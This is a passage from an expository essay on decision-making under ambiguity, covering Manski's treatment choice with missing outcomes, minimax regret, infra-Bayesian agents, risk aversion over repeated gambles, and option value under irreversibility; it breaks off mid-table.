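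A larger study of the same kind doesn't narrow the range of possible success rates. With 1,000 patients, the planner has 300 successes, 100 failures and 600 unknown outcomes, so the success rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. With 100,000 patients, she has 30,000 successes, 10,000 failures and 60,000 unknown outcomes, which gives the same range. The extra patients only reduce the chance error in the two ends of the range.

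Better data would help. If researchers traced half of the missing patients and found that B had succeeded in 75% of them too, the lower bound on B's success rate would rise to 0.525, and B would beat A whatever had happened to the rest.

The planner could also make the common assumption that outcomes are missing at random, which would put B's success rate at exactly 0.75. Manski thinks this is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. For example, patients who recovered may have seen no reason to come back, or patients who got worse may have gone to another hospital.

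Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range. In one of Manski's examples, the records of three clinicians put a treatment's survival rate at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the three groups of patients would have the same survival rate on the treatment, that rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower bound comes from the third range and the upper bound from the second, even though the first range is the narrowest.

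The problem arises even with careful record-keeping, because nobody observes how a patient would have done on the treatment they didn't get. Manski also applies the idea to climate models. Several dozen groups run their own models, past data don't show which is best, and nobody can observe the last century with different emissions.

### What the rules recommend

The planner can give B to everyone, to no one, or to a randomly chosen share δ of the patients. In this section, regret means the shortfall in success rate compared with giving everyone the treatment that is actually better. This benchmark is a higher standard than the floor of a law.

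The maxmin rule gives everyone A because A's 0.5 is higher than B's worst case of 0.3. If B's true rate is 0.9, the regret is 0.4.

A Bayesian needs an estimate of m. If she expects half of the missing patients to have done well, she puts B's success rate at 0.6 and gives everyone B. If she expects less than a third of them to have done well, she gives everyone A. A Bayesian who cares only about the average success rate has no reason to split the patients unless her estimated success rates for the two treatments are exactly equal.

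The minimax regret rule chooses the share for which the largest possible regret is smallest. Let a be A's success rate, and let L and U be the lower and upper bounds on B's. If B is better than A, the patients on A lose out, and the regret is at most (1 − δ)(U − a). If B is worse, the patients on B lose out, and the regret is at most δ(a − L). Giving B to more patients reduces the first quantity and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

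$$(1-\delta)(U-a) = \delta(a-L) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta = \frac{U-a}{U-L}$$

Here, δ is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the largest regret is about 0.13.

| Rule | Share given B | Success rate if B's is 0.3 | Success rate if B's is 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian who expects m = 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Minimax regret | 2/3 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.13 |

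The formula applies whenever A's rate lies between B's bounds. Otherwise, one treatment is better in every possible state, and the rule assigns it to everyone. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a more general result from 2007 that allows outcomes to be missing for both treatments. That rule also splits the patients unless one treatment is better whatever the missing outcomes were.

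When its safe reward was 0.4, the randomising agent opened the other door, whose reward might be either 1 for ever or 0 for ever, with probability 0.6. The same formula gives that probability. In the guessing game where a light came on in 30% of rounds, the same reasoning leads to naming heads about 71% of the time.

If the planner can neither split the patients nor toss a coin, the minimax-regret choice is B, because B's largest regret is 0.2 and A's is 0.4. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives an equivalent rule of treating whenever the midpoint of the bounds exceeds the threshold. The midpoint here is 0.6, which is also the estimate of a Bayesian who expects half of the missing patients to have done well. The Bayesian choice and the minimax-regret choice are therefore always the same when splitting is impossible.

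An infra-Bayesian agent gives everyone A if a single law covers the whole range from 0.3 to 0.9. If separate laws specify different values of m, it acts like the Bayesian and may give everyone B. No study of this kind will change the weights of those laws, because they disagree only about patients whose outcomes nobody records. So, unlike in the bandit example, dividing the range among several laws only expresses an opinion, which the agent will never revise.

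### When the data are also noisy

So far, the planner has known the bounds exactly. A real study gives only estimates of them, and the best rule then depends on how large the sampling error is relative to the distance between the bounds.

Jörg Stoye solved a basic version of this problem in 2012. He considered experiments in which some participants don't follow their assigned treatment, or which sample a different population from the one to be treated. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, give a simple form of the result. Let μ be the part of B's advantage over A that data can reveal, and suppose the true advantage may differ from μ by up to k in either direction. In the example, μ is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and k is 0.3. The study provides an estimate of μ with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. If

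$$k \le \sigma\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.25\,\sigma$$

the planner should give everyone B if the estimate is positive and A if it is negative. If k is larger than this, she should randomise.

More precise data therefore make randomising necessary, which seems backwards. Suppose first that μ is exactly 0. The estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a planner who follows its sign picks B half the time, and her expected regret is at most k/2. Now suppose μ is slightly below 0. If the data are very precise, the estimate is almost certain to be negative and she almost always picks A, even though B's true advantage may be nearly k. Her expected regret can then be nearly k. With noisy data, chance errors in the estimate already make her choice random.

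Under Stoye's rule, the planner makes up for the missing noise by adding a random error to her estimate, then follows the sign of the result. The added error brings the total standard deviation to about 0.8k, however precise the study was. According to *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher's (2026) review of this literature, Stoye's planner ignores the data and gives each treatment a half share when the study's result could differ from the truth by as much as the largest possible effect.

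In the example, 60% of outcomes are missing, so the planner should randomise after a study of just ten patients. If only 2% were missing and about half of the recorded patients did well, k would be 0.01. Following the sign of the estimate would then be optimal for studies of up to about 4,000 patients.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2021) extends Stoye's result to a much wider class of choices between two policies, including ones where the unknown is a whole curve. The optimal rule is again randomised unless the range of possible effects is small relative to the sampling error.

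Yata applied the minimax regret rule to a programme in Burkina Faso that built schools in 132 villages between 2005 and 2008. The ministry had scored 293 villages and chosen the highest-ranking ones, so the data show the programme's effect only near the cutoff. Any conclusion about lower-ranking villages depends on an assumed limit on how quickly school enrolment can change with the score. For a plausible range of limits, under the rule, the ministry should not build schools in the top 20% of the villages that had missed out, because they wouldn't be worth the cost.

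When k is large enough to require randomising, infinitely many rules are optimal. Montiel Olea and colleagues proved in earlier work that these rules have the same largest regret but can recommend different actions given the same data. They also showed that the weaker requirement of avoiding any rule that another rule beats in every state doesn't narrow the choice, because no rule in such problems is beaten in this sense.

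For example, suppose A succeeded in only 25% of cases and a study of 1,000 patients put B's rate between 0.3 and 0.9. B now looks better whatever happened to the missing patients, but Stoye's rule would still give A to about 7% of patients. Montiel Olea and colleagues identified another optimal rule, which randomises for the smallest possible range of estimates. It never randomises when the estimated bounds agree on which treatment is better, so here it gives everyone B. Both rules have the same largest regret because that regret occurs when μ is 0, a value this study has practically ruled out.

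The 2026 paper extends these results approximately to data that aren't normally distributed. For a study so large that chance error hardly matters, it recommends putting the estimated bounds into a formula like Manski's. With A's original success rate of 0.5, the formula again assigns B to about two thirds of the patients.

### Adding a third treatment

An option's regret depends on what else was available, so a new option can change how minimax regret ranks the old ones. Suppose the planner must give every patient the same treatment, and researchers develop a treatment C whose success rate falls steadily as B's rises, from 0.8 if B's is 0.3 to 0.1 if B's is 0.9.

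| Treatment | Success rate if B's is 0.3 | Success rate if B's is 0.9 | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.1 | – | 0.8 |

The planner chooses B when C is unavailable. Adding C makes her switch to A, although she has learned nothing new about A or B. B now looks worse because, if B's success rate is 0.3, she could have achieved 0.8 with C.

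If she can split the patients, C has the opposite effect. A's share falls from a third to zero, and she gives B to about 62% of patients and C to the rest.

Maxmin and Bayesian planners don't have this problem, because they score each option separately. One defence of minimax regret is that a new option changes the regrets of the existing options only if it would be the best choice in some possible state. With C available, the planner might also miss a larger gain than she had thought, and a rule meant to limit missed gains should take this into account.

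This defence explains the reversal but doesn't make it harmless. Whoever draws up the list can change the choice between A and B by adding an option that nobody will use. An agent that has to think up its own options could change its mind about two of them just by thinking of a third. Minimax regret is therefore easiest to defend when there is a good reason for the list to contain exactly those options.

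### Treating similar patients differently

If two thirds of the patients get B, people with the same condition get different treatments, and the planner expects that one group will have received the worse one. In *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity*, Manski (2025) considers the possibility that society would rather treat everyone equally. Montiel Olea and colleagues raise a similar fairness concern and note that a policy covering only part of a population may be inconvenient to run.

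The planner could treat everyone alike by holding a single lottery that gives all the patients B with probability two thirds and A otherwise. Yata shows that the minimax regret problem is the same whether δ is a probability or a share of the population. The largest expected regret is about 0.13 in both cases.

But the lottery protects patients less well than the split does. If B's success rate is 0.9, the split always loses 0.13, while the lottery loses nothing two thirds of the time and 0.4 the rest of the time. A planner who considers a loss twice as large to be more than twice as bad would prefer the split. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) uses such preferences to justify dividing a population between treatments, without relying on missing data.

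Manski's main argument for splitting is that it guards against both possible mistakes, much as an investor avoids putting everything into one asset. If patients arrive in successive groups, splitting also lets the planner learn which treatment is better. Manski proposes using each group's results to choose the shares for the next, which he calls adaptive diversification. Suppose the planner treats 10,000 patients in the first year and records every outcome. About 6,700 get B, enough to estimate its success rate to within about 0.01. In the second year, she can give everyone the better treatment. A maxmin planner would have given everyone A and learned nothing about B.

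The experiment gives some patients the worse treatment in the first year, but without it everyone might get the worse treatment every year. The argument depends on keeping better records than the original study did, because if 60% of the outcomes go missing again, the second group will face the same choice as the first.

### Which possibilities should count?

The share given to B depends only on the two ends of the range. In the example, B fails in every missing patient at one end and succeeds in every one at the other, and both seem unlikely. The table shows how much the answer changes if the planner rules out some values of m.

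| Values of m she admits | Range for B's success rate | Share given B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.90 | 67% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.42 to 0.90 | 83% |
| 0 to 0.75 | 0.30 to 0.75 | 56% |
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.48 | 0% |

The rule uses no probabilities, so a value of m that the planner considers barely plausible counts as much as any other until she excludes it. Opocher notes that the states that produce the largest regret are often implausible, and that critics regard this as a weakness of such rules. He suggests recalculating the worst case after seeing the data, using only the states that remain possible. This would help with the infinitely many optimal rules above, where the worst case occurred at a value of μ that the study had practically excluded, but it wouldn't help with m, because the study excludes none of its values.

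Manski accepts that the list of states is subjective, but argues that it shouldn't be arbitrary. The planner should build it from the data and from assumptions she can defend. If she can't defend an assumption about the missing patients, she should keep the whole range. He also points out that decision theory of this kind deals only with possibilities somebody has thought of.

The planner therefore has to make a judgement, like the choice of a cap in Walley's model. Maxmin requires this judgement only about the lower end of the range, but minimax regret requires it about both ends, so setting the upper end too high can distort the choice as much as setting the lower end too low.

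### Does minimax regret remove the pessimism?

Minimax regret is also a worst-case rule, but it minimizes the largest missed gain instead of maximizing the lowest success rate. It gives the planner no new information about the missing patients. In the example, switching from maxmin to minimax regret reduces the largest possible regret from 0.4 to 0.13. It also lowers the guaranteed success rate from 0.5 to 0.37, so patients do worse under minimax regret if B's rate is 0.3.

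Savage's complaint about ignoring evidence does not apply in most cases to a planner who uses minimax regret. She responds to the data unless the study might be wrong by as much as the largest possible effect. She also takes the possible gains into account.

How cautious she is about the rest remains a choice. Suppose she counts each unit of regret from wrongly using B as K times as bad as a unit of regret from wrongly using A. Equating the two weighted regrets gives

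$$\delta = \frac{U-a}{(U-a)+K(a-L)}$$

B's share is two thirds when K = 1 and a half when K = 2. As K grows, the planner approaches the maxmin choice of giving everyone A. Opocher reports that, in a simple model without missing data, the usual rule of adopting a new treatment only if it passes a test at the 5% level corresponds to a K of about 102, and a test at the 1% level to about 970. With K = 102, the planner would give B to only about 2% of patients, so conventional medical testing can be nearly as cautious as maxmin.

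Equal weights can also lead to boldness that's hard to justify. If the safe option yields 0.1 and nothing is known about the reward for opening the door, which may be anything from 0 to 1, an agent using the formula would open it with probability 0.9. The agent would do so without any evidence that the door is good, and despite the risk of being left with nothing for ever, because the possible gain is nine times the possible loss.

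Minimax regret therefore replaces residual pessimism with a different attitude to the same ignorance. This doesn't solve the problem, but the new attitude is often more reasonable when choosing between two treatments whose worst outcomes are both tolerable.

An agent could also adopt this attitude only towards what it can't learn. Opocher describes a rule by Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide that does roughly this. It finds the largest loss, such as regret, for each possible value of what the data can reveal, then averages these losses using probabilities based on the data. This has the same structure as the infra-Bayesian value, except that the worst case can be the largest regret instead of the lowest reward. Their optimality result is for a single choice after a large study, so it doesn't show that an agent using the rule repeatedly would still learn everything that a maxmin agent with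 a prior over laws can learn.

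## What if there are too few chances to learn?

The health planner couldn't answer her question because most of the outcomes were missing. An agent that sees every outcome can still have too few to learn from. Theorems about regret are little help to it, because they limit the total regret over many rounds and allow almost any loss in the first few.

### What a regret bound allows in a short life

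Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved a standard bound of this kind. An agent chooses among K arms for T rounds, and an adversary sets the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm, called Exp3, gives each arm a weight and picks arms at random, mostly in proportion to these weights. When an arm pays well, its weight goes up. If the agent knows T in advance, its expected regret against the best single arm in hindsight is at most

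$$2.63\sqrt{T K \ln K}$$

With two arms, that is about 3.1√T in total, or 3.1/√T per round.

| Rounds | Limit on average regret per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0031 |

Regret can't exceed 1 per round, so Exp3's bound adds no constraint when there are fewer than 10 rounds. An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin each round has an expected regret of at most 0.5 per round, and Exp3's bound is no better than that until there are 39 rounds.

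With only one choice between two arms, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below 0.5, for the same reason as with the two doors. Exp3's weights are still equal in the first round, so it picks each arm with probability 1/2, and its expected regret is 0.5 if one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. For K arms and T rounds, with T at least K, Auer and colleagues prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20 for some assignment of rewards. The average regret per round that an algorithm can guarantee therefore can't shrink faster than 1/√T, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

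An agent may still learn quickly in an easy problem. The agent described earlier could take a safe 0.4 or a risky option, with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on laws under which the risky option pays at least 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If these minimums hold in every round, not just on average, the agent can try the risky option and return to the safe one for good as soon as a payoff falls below 0.4. Compared with always playing safe for T rounds, it loses at most 0.1 in total under the first law, and gains at least 0.1T and 0.3T under the other two. The weighted result is 0.04T − 0.08, which is negative for one round, zero for two and positive from three onwards. Three rounds are therefore enough to justify trying the risky option in this problem, though other problems need far more rounds than any agent will get.

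### A password and half a lifetime

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game in which the agent types a binary password into a terminal, one digit per round. It earns no reward until it has typed the right password, and after a wrong one it starts again. The game has no traps, and the agent sees everything that happens.

A 10-digit password takes about 500 attempts on average, or 5,000 rounds. A 20-digit password takes about 520,000 attempts, or 10 million rounds. An agent with 100,000 rounds will almost certainly find the first but has only about a 0.5% chance of finding the second. For any fixed length, the agent still learns the password in the limit, but each extra digit doubles the number of attempts.

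The game shows that an agent can need a very long time to learn a small amount of information. Kosoy cites a result by Russo and Van Roy that regret in a bandit setting grows with the square root of the amount of information to be learned. The game counts against a similar bound for problems with states, even one that allows for the time it takes to get from one state to another, because a 20-digit password is only 20 bits of information and the agent can get from any state to any other in about 20 steps. Kosoy regards this, like traps, as a problem with how guarantees are defined and not with the agent. That seems right, because nobody could find the password faster. Pessimism doesn't lower the agent's expected reward here. If a single law leaves the password to Murphy, the agent can try passwords in a random order and get the same expected reward as a Bayesian who thinks all passwords equally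 likely.

Pessimism matters more with Matolcsi's stove, which burns the agent for half its life before it turns things to gold. Suppose the agent normally earns 0.4 per round, but earns 0 while the stove burns it and 1 once the gold starts. If it touches the stove for half its life and no gold appears, its lifetime average falls by 0.2. If the gold does appear, its average rises by 0.1. However long it lives, it should try the stove only if it gives the gold law a weight above two thirds. If the burning period has a fixed length, the required weight depends on how long the agent lives, as the table shows for 1,000 rounds.

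| Agent's lifetime in rounds | Weight on the gold law needed to try the stove |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 7.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07% |

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi excludes laws like this one, whose terms depend on the discount factor. This helps keep the class learnable but does nothing for a particular agent, which has only one lifetime. If that lifetime is 2,000 rounds, testing the permitted law "the stove burns you 1,000 times and then makes gold" harms the agent as much as testing the forbidden one.

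An agent can also spend most of its life acting on a series of shorter promises. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code that promises a long run of rewards if it keeps playing the worse of two actions until a certain round. The rewards don't come, and the agent receives a new message with an apology and a later round. If its prior gives enough weight to each promise and very little to any other explanation for the messages, it will keep playing the worse action for most of its life. Its hypotheses contain no traps and form a learnable class, but that class doesn't include the true environment. Matolcsi calls the prior contrived, and thinks an infra-Bayesian agent with a similar one might be fooled in the same way.

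### Is any choice really single?

A defender of infra-Bayesianism can reply that every choice an agent faces belongs to a lifelong series, and that a choice that looks reckless or timid in isolation may be sensible as part of a policy. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades in cases of ordinary risk, where the odds are known.

Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* started the debate in 1963. He had offered a colleague an even bet to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. If we count losing as 0 and winning as 1, declining a bet yields a sure one third, and accepting it is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. A hundred tosses yield 50 on average, compared with 33.3 for declining them all, and the chance of ending up below 33.3 is less than one in 2,000.

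Samuelson considered this a fallacy. More bets make the average result more predictable but the total less predictable. The standard deviation of the total is 0.5 for one toss and 5 for a hundred. Suppose the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach along the way. Then 100 bets are worse for him than 99, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that the colleague can be consistent if he would accept the single bet at some of those levels of wealth.

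*Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (Thoma 2019) uses the colleague's reasoning to argue against theories that permit more caution than expected utility does. Its main target is a theory by Lara Buchak in which an agent discounts improvements it isn't sure to get. In the version Thoma uses, the agent squares the probability of getting at least a given amount. A single toss is then worth 0.5² = 0.25, less than the sure third. But the agent accepts three or more tosses as a package, and values a hundred at about 47.

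People choose how to travel to work and where to have lunch thousands of times. Thoma argues that an agent that is cautious about single choices will still take nearly every favourable small gamble if it makes one plan for all of them and sticks to it. If it decided afresh each time, knowing when the series would end, it would turn down all hundred tosses. The infra-Bayesian agent makes one plan and sticks to it, since V(π) is the value of a complete policy.

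### A hundred small gambles and a large one

An infra-Bayesian agent isn't cautious when it knows the odds. It would take the single coin toss, because the expected reward of 0.5 is more than the third it would get by declining. To test the reply in a case where the agent is cautious, suppose it doesn't know the odds. It faces the same hundred gambles and then a larger one, which fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 for 200 rounds. Declining the larger gamble is worth 66.7. The agent's only law is that at most 50 of the 101 gambles fail, and Murphy picks which ones. The table compares this agent with one that knows every gamble is a fair coin toss but follows Buchak's rule with squared probabilities.

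| Plan | Value with known odds and Buchak's rule | Worst case under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 100 | 100 |
| Take only the small gambles | 114 | 117 |
| Take only the large gamble | 83 | 33 |
| Take everything | 99 | 51 |

The reply works for the small gambles. Either agent would turn down a single gamble on its own, but both take all hundred. The maxmin agent turns down a single gamble because that one may fail, and takes all hundred because they can't all fail.

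Both agents decline the large gamble, even alongside a hundred small ones. Under Buchak's rule, the small gambles raise its value only from 50 to about 51, far short of 66.7. Under the law, Murphy uses one of his 50 failures on the large gamble, where it does the most damage.

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, argues that a risk-averse agent with enough other risky choices in its future will usually prefer the option with the higher expected value, even in a choice it faces only once. This supports a speculation of Thoma's. But for any given number of other choices, there are stakes high enough to make the agent decline that option. Such decisions are rare, but they are where having the right theory matters most. Wilkinson's examples include choosing a career and starting a war.

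Even a repeated choice may not come up often enough. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. An agent whose utility is the square root of the number cured prefers the sure cure unless it faces the choice more than 2,540 times. (Wilkinson also states that 11 repetitions are enough under Buchak's rule with squared probabilities, but this must be a mistake. The chance of curing anybody in 11 attempts is about 10%, which the rule reduces to 1%. The correct number is about 320,000, which makes Wilkinson's case stronger.)

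### What carries over to the single case

The small gambles were acceptable to the maxmin agent only because its law limited how many could fail in total. Suppose the law instead says only that each gamble yields between 0.3 and 0.9 on average. The worst case for a hundred gambles is then 30, which is again less than 33.3. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over a long series, but Murphy can still pick the bottom of the range every time. The agent benefits from pooling only if its law constrains the series as a whole, or if it can learn from the early gambles and stop.

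The agent needs a law that covers the large gamble in particular. One candidate is "every gamble, including the large one, succeeds with a probability of at least one half". Under this law, the large gamble is worth at least 100, and the agent should take it. If the agent divides its weight between this law and the earlier one, it takes the large gamble once the new law has a weight of about two thirds. The small gambles can't settle which law to trust. If 60 of them succeed, that fits both laws, and even if all of them succeed, the earlier law still allows the large one to fail.

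Knowledge of a mechanism can carry over between cases that share it. Suppose an agent has crossed a hundred frozen ponds, where the worst that could happen was wet feet. It must now decide whether to cross a deep lake or take the long way round. It has learned from the ponds how thick clear ice must be to bear its weight, and this is a fact about ice, so it holds on the lake too. But the agent can't learn from any number of ponds whether a warm spring has thinned the ice in the middle of this lake.

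Suppose the long way round is worth 0.4, a safe crossing 1 and falling in 0. If the agent's only law puts no limit on the chance of thin ice, crossing is worth 0 in the worst case and the agent goes round. Any cap below 60% on that chance would make the agent cross. With a cap of 20%, for example, crossing is worth at least 0.8. The cap must apply to this particular lake, because a law that at most 20% of lakes have thin ice still lets Murphy make this one of them.

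Kosoy's answer to the reader who worried about having a stroke depends on the same step. An agent can't learn its chance of a first stroke from its own past strokes, so it has to use other people's medical histories and a law under which their risks are a guide to its own. If the agent has an unusual condition that nobody has studied, its laws may put no useful limit on the condition's effects, and under the maxmin rule the agent then assumes the worst about them.

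## When does irreversibility justify waiting?

An agent at the edge of a frozen lake can drill a hole and measure the ice before choosing whether to cross or go round. Drilling takes time but leaves both routes open, and the agent can think it worthwhile without being pessimistic. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value", or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974).

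### What an open choice is worth

Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner might replace each uncertain benefit with its average and build the road if the total is positive. Henry proved that a planner who does this takes irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is neutral towards risk.

Suppose a project will either gain 10 million or lose 8 million, with equal probability, and nobody can undo it. Acting now is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1 million on average. Waiting a year costs 1 million. If the agent learns during that year whether the project will gain or lose money, it goes ahead only if the project will gain, so waiting is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 = 4 million on average. The agent should then wait, even though acting now has a positive average value.

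Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let B(d, θ) be the later benefit, where d is the decision to develop or not and θ is the unknown fact. Then

$$\text{option value} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_d B(d,\theta)\Big] - \max_d \mathbb{E}\big[B(d,\theta)\big]$$

The agent decides after learning θ in the first term, but has to decide on averages in the second. The difference is never negative, because an agent that learns θ could ignore it. In the example, the difference is 5 − 1 = 4 million, so the agent should wait as long as waiting costs less than that.

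Imperfect information can justify waiting. If a study gives the right answer with probability a, and the agent acts only on a favourable result, waiting is worth ½(18a − 8) − 1, in millions. This is more than 1 million when a is greater than 2/3.

Irreversibility matters because trying the project would otherwise be a way to learn. Suppose the agent could start now, soon see which case holds, and abandon a bad project for a total loss of 1 million. Acting now would then be worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 million, more than waiting.

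Few studies have estimated how much option value matters in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it had a smaller effect than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. Option value mattered much more in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake. To give up the opportunity to decide a year later, with more information, people wanted compensation equal to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement in water quality.

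### When waiting teaches the agent nothing

If the agent learns nothing during the year's delay, it faces the same choice afterwards and has spent 1 million. Waiting is then worth 1 − 1 = 0, so acting now is better. Fisher likewise argues that the option to postpone an investment has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

Option value can't justify residual pessimism, because the agent has nothing to wait for. The health planner, for example, has no reason to wait for another study whose records have the same gaps.

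The argument also doesn't support refusing forever. The OECD chapter shows that if developing a forest might turn out to be better than preserving it, an agent that can learn should prefer to wait rather than commit permanently to preservation. In the example, never acting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 4 million.

An agent often doesn't know when an answer will come. Suppose it arrives in any given year with probability r, and each year of waiting costs 1 million. Waiting until it arrives is worth 5 − 1/r million on average, which is more than 1 million only if r is above one quarter. The agent should therefore wait if it expects an answer within about two years, but act now if it expects one in ten.

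Waiting can be worthwhile even if nothing is learned, provided the action itself improves with time, for example because its cost is falling. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* lists this as the only reason besides learning to prefer acting later.

### What information is worth to a maxmin agent

A maxmin agent compares the worst cases of acting now, waiting to learn and never acting. If p is the lowest chance of success it considers possible, acting now is worth 18p − 8 and waiting is worth 10p − 1. The table gives the values in millions.

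| Chance of success | Act now | Wait and learn | Never act | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Waits |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −2.6 | 2 | 0 | Waits |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | −7.1 | −0.5 | 0 | Never acts |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | −8 | −1 | 0 | Never acts |

With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, the agent sensibly refuses to take the project without more information, but is willing to pay for that information. With no limits on the probability, it refuses both the project and the information, because in the worst case the project is bad and the agent has spent 1 million to confirm it. Even if the information were free, this agent would have no reason to look, because the worst case would be 0, the same as if it never took the project.

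A Bayesian would also refuse to pay, but only if it thought success had less than a 10% chance. The maxmin agent refuses as long as it cannot rule out a chance that low. Its uncertainty therefore keeps it from buying the evidence that would resolve it.

Separate laws help here, as they did with the bandits. Suppose the agent gives weight w to a law under which the project succeeds, and the rest to a law that allows anything. Waiting is worth 10w − 1, so the agent waits for the answer if w exceeds 0.1. If it couldn't learn, it would take the project only if w exceeded 0.44. An agent with w = 0.15 would therefore investigate the project, but would reject it if it had to decide without learning more.

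The agent's laws must also guarantee a high enough probability that the study works. Suppose the project's chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.7, but the law allows the study to produce no result. Murphy then ensures that it never produces one, so paying for the study has a worst case of −1 million. If the law instead guarantees that the study works with probability at least r, whether or not the project is good, the worst case is (3r − 1) million, and the agent pays for the study only if r is above one third.

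### Does the prospect of learning always call for more caution?

In the project example, today's choice affected the future only by closing off an option. Many real choices also affect the future directly. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) study a good that may turn out to be toxic, such as a fuel whose emissions accumulate. The later damage is proportional to the accumulated stock. They compare two societies that face the same risk, where only one expects scientists to learn more before the second period, and ask whether that society should consume less today.

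The question comes from the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious and irreversible damage. The usual argument for delay is that a society that will soon know more can then adjust its efforts to the real danger.

Expecting to learn has two opposite effects. The society will be able to consume freely if the good proves safe and cut back if it doesn't, so on average it will be better off later and has less reason to hold back now. But its later consumption also becomes less predictable, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today. For a utility function v, the two effects depend on

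$$A = -\frac{v''}{v'} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P = -\frac{v'''}{v''}$$

Gollier and colleagues prove that better information calls for less consumption today only if absolute prudence, P, is more than twice absolute risk aversion, A. Absolute risk aversion measures dislike of gambles, and absolute prudence measures how much more someone saves when their future becomes riskier. If utility is a power function of x with relative risk aversion γ, then A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, so the condition is γ < 1.

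They then add irreversibility by assuming that the toxic stock can't shrink faster than it naturally decays. The table combines their results with a measure of each utility function's risk aversion.

| Utility | Sure amount as good as an even chance of 100 or 200 | Effect of expected learning on consumption today | Effect if the stock is also irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | 146 | Falls | Falls further |
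| Logarithm (γ = 1) | 141 | None | Falls if enough learning is expected |
| −1/x (γ = 2) | 133 | Rises | Can rise or fall |

In the simulation with square-root utility, the society starts with even odds between two levels of damage. If it expects research to shift those odds to 70:30 one way or the other, it cuts today's consumption from 10 to 4. With irreversibility, it cuts consumption to less than 2.

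In the table, more risk-averse societies have less reason to hold back while they wait for science. Gollier and colleagues report that published estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle which row applies. Outside a standard family of utility functions, whether to hold back also depends on the particular risk. An agent that maximises expected reward faces the same problem, because γ then describes how its designer converted consumption into reward. In Gollier and colleagues' model, irreversibility by itself favours restraint, but the overall effect of expected learning may not.

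### How Knightian uncertainty changes the timing

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) applies the maxmin rule to a firm that owns a patent and can build a factory now or a year later. Once built, the factory has no other use. Suppose, ignoring interest, that it costs 10 million and earns 4 million in the first year. In the second and last year, it earns 16 million in a boom and 4 million in a slump. A firm that builds now gets both years' profits. A firm that waits gives up the first year's profit but builds only if there is a boom.

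| Situation | Build now | Wait | Value of the patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom has a chance of 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Same chance, but profits are 20 or 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Profits of 16 or 4, boom has a chance of 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

More risk makes the firm wait and raises the value of its patent, because the firm gains from bigger booms and can avoid bigger slumps. Knightian uncertainty also makes the firm wait, but it cuts the patent's value by more than half, and the firm waits only because the value of building now falls even more.

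Nishimura and Ozaki prove the same contrast for a firm that can build at any time and whose profits grow at an unpredictable rate. Let ρ be its discount rate, μ the average growth rate and σ the volatility of profits. Knightian uncertainty of degree κ means that the average growth rate could be anywhere from μ − κσ to μ + κσ. A factory with a current profit of π is then worth

$$W = \frac{\pi}{\rho - \mu + \kappa\sigma}$$

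The next table uses their formulas with a discount rate of 10%. Yearly profits are shown as a percentage of the cost of building.

| Situation | Profit at which the factory is worth its cost | Profit at which the firm builds |
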